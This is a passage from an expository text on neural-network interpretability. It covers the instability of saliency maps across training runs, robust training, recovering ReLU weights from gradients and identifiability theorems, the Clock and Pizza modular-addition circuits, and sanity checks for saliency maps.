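That result counts against treating a map as a description of the network it came from, and it fits the idea that a map largely describes the images. But it does not isolate the effect of the implicit model. The four networks differ by almost six percentage points in accuracy, so their probabilities must differ as well as their logits. The penalty on large gradients also produced the most recognisable images without using any explicit model of the data, and Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why.

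### How much maps vary between training runs

It takes no deliberate change to get different maps. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of one 18-layer network on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and varied only the random starting weights and the random choices made during training. Accuracy on held-out images stayed between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image they averaged the 30 gradient maps to get a mean map μ, calculated the standard deviation σ of every pixel across the maps, and compared the overall sizes of the two:

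signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The average ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than what their maps had in common. The ratio for plain gradients ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 across three architectures and two datasets.

Methods designed to improve on plain gradients did not solve the problem. Integrated gradients had ratios from 0.58 to 0.74 and SmoothGrad from 0.47 to 0.88, while SHAP did worse than plain gradients, at 0.25 to 0.42. Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1. It takes gradients with respect to the values in an internal layer and produces a much coarser map.

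Starting weights are only part of the cause. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy the same starting weights, so that the runs differed only in random choices during training, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, meaning the variation fell from 1.4 to 1.2 times the shared signal. This fits a more general finding in *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) that even an extremely small disturbance early in training makes two otherwise identical runs drift apart. Architecture matters too. In smaller networks that classify pictures of clothes, maps became less stable with more layers and more stable with wider ones, and adding ReLUs or another nonlinear step caused the largest drop in stability.

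Averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5. This suits Woerl and colleagues, who want to use classifiers to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. It doesn't help someone who wants to find the circuit of one particular network, because the average is not the map of any single network.

Networks can agree on the labels of most individual cases, which is a stricter test than equal accuracy, and still have different maps. Black and colleagues measured agreement in both labels and maps on seven datasets, using networks that differed only in their random seed. On a dataset for recognising epileptic seizures, 24 networks all gave the same label to 94% of the test cases. But two networks' lists of the five most important features for the same case overlapped by only 12% on average, compared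 with 14% for two different cases in one network. The result depends heavily on the dataset. On Adult, a census dataset, the overlap was 83% between networks and 46% between different cases in one network.

Since the gradients differ, these networks must compute different functions, but the maps alone do not show that they work differently inside. Woerl and colleagues think that part of the variation arises because the networks use different features of the same object, which would be a real difference between them. But some of it could come from leftover weights in directions that the data never take, and some from the same function being added to every logit. Neither of these affects how a network classifies a real image. Two networks' maps may therefore differ even if their circuits do not differ in any way that matters.

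### Whether robust training helps

Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, accepts that two models can agree at infinitely many points and still have very different gradients. He says the simple fix is to train networks to be robust, so that small changes to the input have little effect on the output. This smooths the function, which makes its gradients "less arbitrary".

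There is good support for this in Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They split the gradient into a part along the data surface and a part pointing off it. For very small random noise u with standard deviation σ in each direction, the average squared change in the output is

average of ( f(x + u) − f(x) )² ≈ σ² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

If the noise points only off the surface, the same formula holds with the gradient replaced by its off-surface part. So a network's gradient lies almost entirely along the surface if and only if its output changes much less under off-surface noise than under noise in general.

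Robust training can shrink the off-surface part of the gradient without reducing accuracy, because a classifier needs some slope along the surface to tell the classes apart but none off it. Training does not have to favour either part explicitly. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient, for example, applies equally in all directions. Melamed and colleagues prove a similar result for a common penalty on large weights. With this penalty, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ), where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. If ηλ is 0.001, less than 1% of a leftover weight remains after 5,000 steps. In the example with x3, this would bring the stray components of 0.8 and −0.3 close to zero.

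Srinivas and colleagues saw the predicted effect in 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training. As they increased the emphasis on robustness, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. The gradients also came to resemble those of a separate generative model of the images. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the surface fell too, accuracy dropped steeply and the resemblance faded. They say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training has this effect in deep networks.

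The gradients of robust networks do better show which part of an image matters. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images from two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and one with a meaningless pattern, and randomly placed the digit at the top or the bottom. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. Srinivas and colleagues accordingly revise the earlier hypothesis about implicit models to say that gradients should follow the parts of the data that bear on the class rather than the data as a whole.

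The remedy does not help in the same way with circuits, because robustness is a property of the function. Network B is as robust around (3, 1) as Network A, since their outputs change by equal amounts there. Likewise, a rebuilt version of any robust network is just as robust as the original.

Robust training even strengthens the argument in one respect. If two networks agree on the data, their full gradients become more alike as the off-surface parts approach zero. Suppose we trained Networks A and C further on inputs along the edges of the square, with a penalty on large gradients. At (0.9, 0), both would have to keep a slope of 1 in the x1 direction, while the penalty would push the second components of their gradients, −1 and 1, towards zero. Both gradients would approach (1, 0), regardless of how much of each network's original internal procedure remained.

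Robust training might still influence which circuit a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found that, in small artificial models, training against adversarial changes to the input reduced superposition, the overlapping storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Superposition makes single units hard to interpret. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that the reduction does not always occur and depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), robust models have less overlap because they drop more features, particularly those that small changes to the input can disrupt. The paper leaves for later work whether that makes real networks easier to interpret.

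Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. He trained two copies from the same weights on the same text in the same order, one normally and the other to withstand small adversarial changes to its internal representation of each word. Both copies remained more than 99% accurate at completing sentences like "After Ann and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with the right name. He then searched each copy for a set of connections that could reproduce most of this behaviour while all other connections carried values from a prompt with the names swapped.

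| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Connections needed, ordinary copy | Connections needed, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy also had 26% fewer active features at the relevant words. The advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all four robust models that passed his checks, and again with a second body of text. This is decent evidence that robust training can produce a more compact circuit, although it comes from one small model, one kind of attack and one task on which the copies were equally good. The counts are also coarse, because he tried only certain sizes.

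Elimadi found these circuits by measuring and replacing values inside both copies. A smaller circuit may be easier to find that way, but the experiment does not make it visible in an input gradient. Srinivas does not claim that smoothness settles the question for a network's internals. He considers internal features just as arbitrary as gradients, and which kind of penalty would help there is, in his view, an open question.

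## What gradients at many inputs reveal about the weights

Networks A and B have the same gradient at (3, 1), but gradients at many inputs contain far more information than the gradient at one. Adding up the slopes along a line gives the change in output between its ends, so a complete set of gradients determines a network's function up to an added constant. Gradients can therefore reveal the weights only as far as the function determines them. In a ReLU network, the function can determine the weights almost completely, and we can find them by looking at where the gradient changes.

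### Where the gradient jumps

A ReLU network is linear in any region of input space where no hidden unit switches on or off, so its gradient is constant there. Take this example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − 2·ReLU(x2)

Suppose the input moves in a straight line from (−3, 1) to (3, −2). At the start, only the unit ReLU(x2) is on, and the gradient is (0, −2). That unit turns off at (−1, 0), where the gradient jumps to (0, 0). At (2, −1.5) the other unit turns on and the gradient jumps to (3, 4).

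A single gradient is a sum over all the active units. If only one unit switches between two nearby inputs, subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only that unit's contribution. The jump at (2, −1.5) equals the incoming weights of the unit that switched, (3, 4), times its outgoing weight of 1. The jump at (−1, 0) is (0, 2), the incoming weights (0, 1) times the outgoing weight −2, with the sign reversed because the unit turned off.

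### Recovering a network with one hidden layer

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this observation into an algorithm. Their concern was secrecy, since a company that keeps its model private but publishes saliency maps may be giving the model away. Their theorem covers networks of the form

f(x) = Σ_{i=1}^{h} w_i · ReLU(A_i · x)

with h hidden units and no biases. A_i is the vector of weights into unit i, and w_i is its outgoing weight. The theorem assumes that every A_i has length 1, that no two of them lie along the same line, and that they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Milli and colleagues regard only linear independence as a real restriction, because one can usually meet the other conditions by rescaling or merging units. It requires at least as many inputs as hidden units.

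The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a random line through input space and a long stretch of it.
2. Compare the gradients at the two ends and the middle of the stretch. Keep a half over which the gradient changes, starting with the left one, and repeat until the stretch is tiny. The difference between the gradients at its ends is then w_i·A_i or −w_i·A_i for some unit i.
3. Continue from just beyond that point until the search has found h jumps.
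4. Work out on which side of its switching point each unit is active. Each jump has two candidate units that face opposite ways, so there are 2h candidates, each with an unknown coefficient. Running the network at h inputs from one region, and at the negatives of those inputs, gives 2h linear equations for the coefficients.

In the example, the search finds (0, 2) and (3, 4). The candidates are ReLU(2x2), ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) and their mirror images ReLU(−2x2) and ReLU(−3x1 − 4x2). The network outputs 5 at (1, 1), 8 at (2, 1), and 0 at the negatives of both. If s1 and s2 are the coefficients of ReLU(2x2) and ReLU(3x1 + 4x2), then 2·s1 + 7·s2 = 5 and 2·s1 + 10·s2 = 8, so s1 = −1 and s2 = 1. The mirror images have coefficients of 0. The result is ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − ReLU(2x2), which is the original network with one unit rescaled.

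The algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ after on the order of h·log(h/δ) queries. It can fail if two switching points are too close together on the line or if one lies outside the chosen stretch, and it reports when this happens. The bound does not depend on the input dimension d because each gradient supplies d numbers at once. The network has dh + h weights, so at least about h gradients are necessary, and the algorithm uses only a logarithmic factor more. With outputs alone, it would take roughly d times as many queries.

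Milli and colleagues also tried the cruder method of collecting gradients from image classifiers and training a new network to reproduce them. This needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than training on outputs, even when they did not know the original's architecture. The method is useful for copying a model's behaviour, but not for finding its circuit.

Linear independence matters because some networks without it are truly ambiguous. These two have the same output for every input:

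- ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2)
- ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2)

At (3, 1), both networks output 4. The upper one adds 3 and 1 from two units, while the lower one gets 4 from a single unit. Both have three units, and neither contains a copy or a cancelling pair. Each unit in one network switches at the same inputs as its mirror image in the other. The differences between the outputs of the mirror images are x1, x2 and −x1 − x2, which add up to zero, so the two networks have the same output at every input.

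### Networks A and B at many inputs

Networks A and B also violate the assumption. Network A's two weight vectors point in opposite directions, and Network B has three weight vectors but only two inputs. Their gradients still jump. If several units of a one-hidden-layer network switch at the same place, the gradient's jump there is the sum of the units' individual jumps.

When both inputs are positive, each network's gradient jumps only at x1 = x2. As x1 rises past x2, Network A's first unit turns on and adds (1, −1) to the gradient. Its second unit turns off, which removes (−1, 1) and so adds another (1, −1), for a total change of (2, −2). In Network B, a single unit with outgoing weight 2 turns on and produces the same change.

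Negative inputs separate the networks. Network B's gradient also jumps at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, where the units that hold x1 and x2 switch. Network A's does not. But two further units remove this difference:

Extended Network B = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Since ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) equals x1 for every number x1, the last four terms add up to x2 − x1. The extended network therefore outputs |x1 − x2| for every input.

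| Crossing | Jump in Network A | Jump in Network B | Jump in extended Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = x2, towards larger x1 | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| x1 = 0, towards positive x1 | none | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) + (1, 0) = (0, 0) |
| x2 = 0, towards positive x2 | none | (0, 1) | (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (0, 0) |

Gradients cannot distinguish Network A from the five-unit network, no matter which inputs are used, setting aside the values that software returns at creases. If set to look for one jump, Milli and colleagues' algorithm would rebuild Network A from the gradients of either network. The search would find (2, −2) or its negative, and solving the equations would give each of the two candidate units a coefficient of ½.

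However, a small change to one weight would break this tie. If the weight from x1 to Network A's second unit were −1.01 instead of −1, then at x1 = 3 one unit would switch at x2 = 3 and the other at x2 = 3.03, and the gradient between those points would be (0, 0). The single jump would split into two, each revealing one unit. The weight vectors would also be linearly independent, so the theorem would apply. Networks whose jumps coincide or cancel exactly are rare among networks with random weights, though they are easy to construct.

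### Deeper networks

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) extended the approach to any number of layers. In the paper, a unit's boundary is the set of inputs at which the unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit has a flat boundary, whose equation gives the unit's weights and bias up to scale and sign. A deeper unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, and the bend reveals the weight between the two units.

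For example, suppose a second-layer unit applies ReLU to 2·ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2. Where x1 is negative, its boundary is the horizontal line x2 = 2. Where x1 is positive, the boundary is 2x1 + x2 = 2, which has slope −2. This slope shows that the weight from the unit holding x1 is twice the weight from the unit holding x2.

Their procedure needs only the network's outputs, which it uses to find points where the slope changes. It fits a flat sheet to the boundary around each point and tests whether the boundary still lies on that sheet far away. If it does, the boundary belongs to a first-layer unit. The procedure then follows the remaining boundaries to where they cross known ones, measures how they bend there, and works up through the layers.

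The theorem behind it covers fully connected ReLU networks that meet two conditions. First, the function's slope must change whenever the set of active units changes. The extended Network B violates this condition at x1 = 0. Second, the boundaries of any two connected units must cross. Under these conditions, for all weights except a set of zero volume, the boundaries determine the architecture and all the hidden layers' weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling units.

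In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. Some of the networks had learned to classify handwritten digits, but they had only 10 units in most layers. The method fails if the network has pooling layers, as many image classifiers do, or if the outputs are noisy. It also does not work for smooth activation functions, because it relies on sharp creases. However, Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the function of a tanh network also determines its weights under certain conditions.

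A few second-layer weights were not recovered, and some weights are impossible to recover. For example, the unit ReLU(ReLU(−x1) − 3·ReLU(x1) − 1) is on only when x1 is below −1, where ReLU(x1) is zero. Replacing the 3 with 100 therefore changes no hidden value, so this ambiguity matters little for a circuit.

### Which networks are identifiable

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call such a change a hidden symmetry, meaning a change to the weights, other than reordering or rescaling units, that leaves the function the same. They list four sources:

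- a unit that never turns on;
- two connected units that are never on together;
- a later layer that flattens out detail created by earlier ones;
- hidden values that stay within a flat surface, so that the next layer's weights for directions off the surface are partly free.

The last of these resembles the example of an input x3 that is always zero, but it occurs inside the network.

A network is identifiable if its weights have no hidden symmetry. Several theorems establish that some fully connected ReLU networks are identifiable. They differ in which architectures they cover and which alternative networks they rule out. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) compare the earlier theorems, including one by Phuong and Lampert (2020), and prove the most general one.

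| Theorem | Architectures | Weights that the function fixes | Rivals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Körding | Any depth | Those that meet the two conditions on boundaries, apart from exceptional cases | Networks that meet the same conditions |
| Phuong and Lampert | Layers at least two units wide that never widen after the input | An open set | All networks of the same architecture except those with exceptional weights |
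| Grigsby and colleagues | Hidden layers at least as wide as the input | A set of positive volume | Networks that meet Rolnick and Körding's conditions |
| Grillo and Montúfar | Input and hidden layers at least two units wide | An open set | All networks of the same architecture |

The entries for Rolnick and Körding and for Grigsby and colleagues follow Grillo and Montúfar's reading, which is narrower than the original papers suggest. Rolnick and Körding's reconstruction does not by itself rule out a rival network that violates their conditions. It can also leave open on which side of its boundary a unit in the last hidden layer is active, as in the pair of three-unit networks above. Grillo and Montúfar found a gap in the 2023 proof, because a later layer could be switched off exactly where an earlier crossing needed to be visible. Their own construction closes the gap by keeping at least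 one unit in each layer active throughout the relevant region.

A network with N weights and biases corresponds to a point in N-dimensional space. A set of such points is open if, from any point in it, every small enough change to the weights and biases stays inside the set. Identifiability in an open set therefore does not depend on a numerical coincidence, and random weights have some chance of landing there. That chance may be tiny, because an open set can be as small as the range of numbers between 0.1 and 0.1001. The theorem does not show that training leads there, and the "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not to settings of their weights.

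The same paper proves that some networks do have hidden symmetries. Every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer (including the input and output), and at least four units in the last hidden layer also has an open set of weights that are not identifiable. This ambiguity does not come from spare units, because no network of the same depth with some of the units removed computes the same function.

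It comes from two units in the last hidden layer that are always on. Such units act linearly, so one can mix their values and undo the mixing at the output. Suppose they compute p = 2y1 + y2 and q = y1 + 2y2 from earlier values y1 and y2, which are never negative, and the two outputs use p and q. One could replace p with p + 0.1q, which is 2.1y1 + 1.2y2, and subtract 0.1q at the output. Braun and colleagues exploited the same freedom in networks with no nonlinear function, but here it is confined to two units. Mixing changes what a single unit holds, but the pair still carries the same information.

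### How common identifiable weights are

For one family of networks the share is known exactly. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied networks with two hidden layers, the first having at least two units but no more than there are inputs. Apart from exceptional weights, such a network fails to be identifiable only in these cases:

- some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never on;
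- some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on;
- every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and negative values for all its other weights and its bias.

If each sign is independently positive or negative with equal probability, these conditions give the share of networks that are identifiable. That share is about 99% with 10 units in each hidden layer. It falls to about 38% with 10 units in the first layer and 1,000 in the second, because among so many units some are likely to be always on or always off.

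Greater depth appears to make hidden symmetries much more common. Grigsby and colleagues sampled 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and estimated the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights could alter the function. If this number is below its maximum, some weights can vary continuously without changing the function. The table shows the share of networks that reached the maximum, for architectures whose input and hidden layers all have the same width.

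| Width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

These networks were untrained, and reaching the maximum does not rule out every hidden symmetry. The low shares for deeper networks also overstate the problem for someone interested in circuits, because one unit that is permanently off puts a network below the maximum, even though its working part may be completely determined.

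### What remains of the argument

These results show that gradients can determine every weight, up to reordering and rescaling, if the architecture is known, the weights are identifiable and inputs can be chosen freely. This refutes the broad claim that no amount of gradient evidence is informative about a network's internals. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about a single saliency map, because one map gives the gradient in only one region and contains no jumps between regions.

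These algorithms compare inputs so close together that only one unit switches between them, which is far from how saliency maps are ordinarily used. Two photographs usually differ in the state of many units, so the difference between their gradients is again a sum of many contributions. Maps that show only absolute values also discard the signs needed to subtract one gradient from another.

Even with a free choice of inputs, the ambiguity returns once the architecture is open. Identifiability excludes rivals of the same architecture, and every network has larger equivalents with copied or cancelling units. The rivals need not be padded versions of each other either. Grillo and Montúfar give several networks for the function

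min(0, max(x2 − x1 + 1, −x2))

One network's first layer computes ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), followed by two more hidden units. Another's computes ReLU(x2 + 1) and ReLU(−x1 + 2x2 + 1), followed by only one more. The function they share has three creases that meet at a point, and the networks differ in which crease comes from the first layer. Gradients can't reveal this difference because both networks compute the same function. Their weights are exceptional in the same sense as Network A's, and slightly different weights would generally remove the ambiguity.

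Restricting the inputs creates ambiguity without any such coincidence. If both inputs are zero or more, as pixel brightnesses are, this network equals |x1 − x2| for every c ≥ 0:

2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + c·x2) + (1 + c)·ReLU(x2)

Network B is the case c = 0. With c = 1, the architecture is the same, but one hidden unit holds x1 + x2 instead of x1. Reversing the comparing unit gives another version, 2·ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2). Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that these are the only kinds of freedom in a typical one-hidden-layer network with non-negative inputs and no spare units. Units that switch on or off within the allowed region keep their boundaries but may face either way. Units that are always on can change as long as their total contribution keeps the network's output the same. The non-negative case matters beyond pixel inputs, because every layer that follows a ReLU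 layer receives only non-negative values.

Real data restrict the inputs much further. A boundary that isn't near any photograph cannot be detected from the gradients at photographs, and the weights that produce it can differ between two networks that agree on every photograph. Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finite data as an open problem.

People who study circuits usually have the whole network, including its architecture and weights, so reconstructing the weights from gradients would give them no new information. They would still have to work out which units act together to produce a behaviour and what quantities those units represent, and one set of weights can have several correct descriptions of that kind.

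## What experiments on trained networks show

Recovering every weight from gradients is much harder than deciding which of two known procedures a network follows. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used gradients for the easier task in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock, and described two procedures the networks used.

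The networks were transformers, which have an attention step that mixes the values held at different input positions. Zhong and colleagues trained some networks with standard attention, which calculates the mixing proportions from the input, and others with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Each network looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each of its two input numbers and produces 59 logits, one per possible answer. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers and kept only the networks that answered all the other pairs correctly.

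### Clock and Pizza

Both procedures use embeddings that lie on a circle. The number t has the embedding

E_t = (cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number. A trained network usually has several such circles, each with its own k.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two embeddings by means of the identities

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = cos wa · sin wb + sin wa · cos wb

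These are the coordinates of the point at the angle of the sum. The logit for each candidate answer c depends on how close c's position on the circle is to that point:

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

The identities require multiplying the coordinates of one embedding by those of the other. Standard attention can do this because it multiplies values by attention weights that depend on the input.

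The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead. On an ordinary 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 1 and 1 is at 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and 7 and 1 are at opposite ends of a line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one such line. The region closest to each line consists of two opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name. In symbols,

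midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint's direction is half the angle of the sum, or the exact opposite if the first factor is negative. Taking absolute values removes this ambiguity, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t doubles the angle. ReLUs can compute absolute values in pairs, as in Network A, so no multiplication of inputs is necessary. The result is

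Pizza logit ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because when a and b are almost opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is near the centre and all the logits shrink towards zero. Several circles help, since two numbers that are opposite on one may not be opposite on another.

### The gradient test

The Pizza logit depends on the two embeddings only through their sum. Moving E_a by a small amount therefore has the same effect as moving E_b by that amount, and the gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are equal. For the Clock, differentiating the logit gives

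gradient with respect to E_a = (cos(w(c − b)), sin(w(c − b)))

gradient with respect to E_b = (cos(w(c − a)), sin(w(c − a)))

Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is w(a − b), so they are equal only if a = b.

Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called gradient symmetricity. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors:

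gradient symmetricity = average over (a, b, c) in S of cos-sim( ∂Q_abc/∂E_a , ∂Q_abc/∂E_b )

Q_abc is the logit for answer c given inputs a and b, and S is a set of 100 random triples. An exact Pizza would score 1, while the similarity for an exact Clock is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs.

They also used a gradient-free measure called distance irrelevance. It is how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by how much it varies among all pairs. The score is near 0 for a Pizza, where the difference largely determines the correct logit, and closer to 1 for a Clock, where the difference is unimportant.

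| Measure | Network with constant attention | Network with standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when only three circles of the embedding remain | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with constant attention was a Pizza and the other was a Clock. The Pizza's gradients are not perfectly symmetric, partly because a skip connection carries the second number's embedding past the attention step. When the researchers kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

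They then trained many networks with attention somewhere between constant and standard. Networks were more likely to use the Clock as attention got closer to standard, though wider networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock later. Networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1. The measures reflect more than the type of attention, because one very wide network with standard attention also scored as a Pizza, with gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and distance irrelevance of 0.156. But they only apply to networks with circular embeddings, which just 34% of the one-layer networks had.

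### Why the test could tell them apart

The networks gave the same answers but different logits, so they were not functionally equivalent. On a circle with k = 1, the correct answer to 0 + 29 has a logit of 1 in an exact Clock and about 0.03 in an exact Pizza. Distance irrelevance distinguishes the two using their logits, without computing a gradient.

The inputs are whole numbers, so the network's output has no derivative with respect to them. Zhong and colleagues also had to differentiate with respect to the embeddings instead, which are values inside the network. This makes their measure sensitive to some internal details. Suppose a Pizza has separate embeddings for its two inputs. Rotating every embedding of the second number by 90 degrees and undoing the rotation in the next layer would leave the logits unchanged for every pair of numbers, but gradient symmetricity would drop from 1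 to 0. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks with separate embeddings, the two sets often lined up even though nothing required them to.

The embeddings also occupy only 59 points, and the gradient at one of them describes how the output would change if the embedding moved slightly, to a vector that represents no number. Two networks could therefore have equal logits for all 3,481 pairs and still differ in gradient symmetricity, just as Networks A and C agree at four points but have different gradients nearby.

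Symmetric gradients are good evidence against a Clock but much weaker evidence for a Pizza, because every network that begins by adding the embeddings has symmetric gradients, whatever it does next. A network could add the embeddings and then recognise each of the 1,770 possible unordered pairs separately, like a lookup table, and its gradient symmetricity would still be 1. Zhong and colleagues therefore used gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock and treated distance irrelevance as decisive for the Pizza. They define the Pizza by its pattern of logits rather than by its wiring, because the factor that depends on a − b appears in any symmetric combination of the four embedding coordinates.

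"The Clock and the Pizza" examines the weights of one related network, which had no attention. About 44 hidden values served one of its circles, and their weighted sum closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle, as the Pizza algorithm requires. The evidence for the Pizza therefore comes from weights, altered embeddings and logits. After that work had established the candidate algorithms and the gradients each would produce, a gradient measure could help sort hundreds of networks.

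### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 dispute that the networks had learned different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem gives a way to find a number from its remainders. For example, if a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Since 59 is prime, it cannot be factored into smaller moduli like this. But each circle in the network groups the 59 numbers differently, and each hidden unit is active for numbers that are close together on its circle. The network combines several circles to single out the correct answer.

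On this account, Clock and Pizza share a strategy but can carry it out with quite different low-level circuits. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that one programmer implements with a queue and another with a linked list. Their evidence is that nearly all first-layer units, in every architecture they tried, receive approximately the same kind of total before the ReLU:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

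where φ and ψ are fixed angles, called phases, that differ from unit to unit.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had presented as typical and examined the total input to each hidden unit that served one circle. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm do, rather than the ring that an exact Clock would produce.

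If both networks contain the Pizza's disc, something else must explain the large gap in gradient symmetricity. For a single unit of the form above, the gradient of its total is (cos φ, −sin φ) with respect to E_a and (cos ψ, −sin ψ) with respect to E_b, so the angle between the two gradients is φ − ψ. Gradient symmetricity therefore largely measures how well the two phases match across the active units, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also interpret it.

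Experiments on simpler networks without attention show that low gradient symmetricity does not prove that a network uses the Clock algorithm. Networks that add the two embeddings at the start must have matching phases, and they scored high on symmetricity, while networks that place the embeddings side by side can learn different phases and scored low. The side-by-side networks also had high distance irrelevance, so they resembled Clocks on both measures, although they had no attention step with which to multiply the inputs.

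The claim that the two attention types are nearly the same is less secure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared them with a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. It was only 0.03 for the inputs at which hidden units were most active, but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, this time calculated over all of the roughly 205,000 triples. The networks with standard attention varied widely, and some were indistinguishable from networks with constant attention, but overall the gradients differed a great deal. They also report that a few units in the networks with standard attention respond directly to the sum a + b, as multiplication would allow. The original score of 33% is consistent with such a mixture, since it lies between the scores of an exact Clock (0%) and an exact Pizza (100%).

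The gradients therefore reflected a real difference in how the logits respond to the two embeddings. That difference could distinguish two algorithms or two versions of the same algorithm, depending on how finely one describes a circuit, and measuring more gradients would not settle which.

### Randomizing the weights of image classifiers

Researchers have no short list of candidate circuits for image classifiers, so they have tested saliency maps in other ways. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps change when the network does. They were concerned that people trusted maps because they looked plausible, when even an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a classifier, produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps.

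The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until none were left. This took 17 stages for the image classifier Inception v3. The test compared the saliency map at each stage with the original, using the rank order of the pixel scores and measures of visual similarity. The paper also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others. A separate test trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

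Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the weights became random, so they passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed, so it failed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the signed ranking of the pixels lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. These methods multiply a gradient by the image, so the image remains visible even if the gradient is noise.

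Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so an untrained network's map may highlight it too. Two similar maps would then reveal little about the method. They designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from an untrained network's map:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
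- They added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to one particular group of classes.

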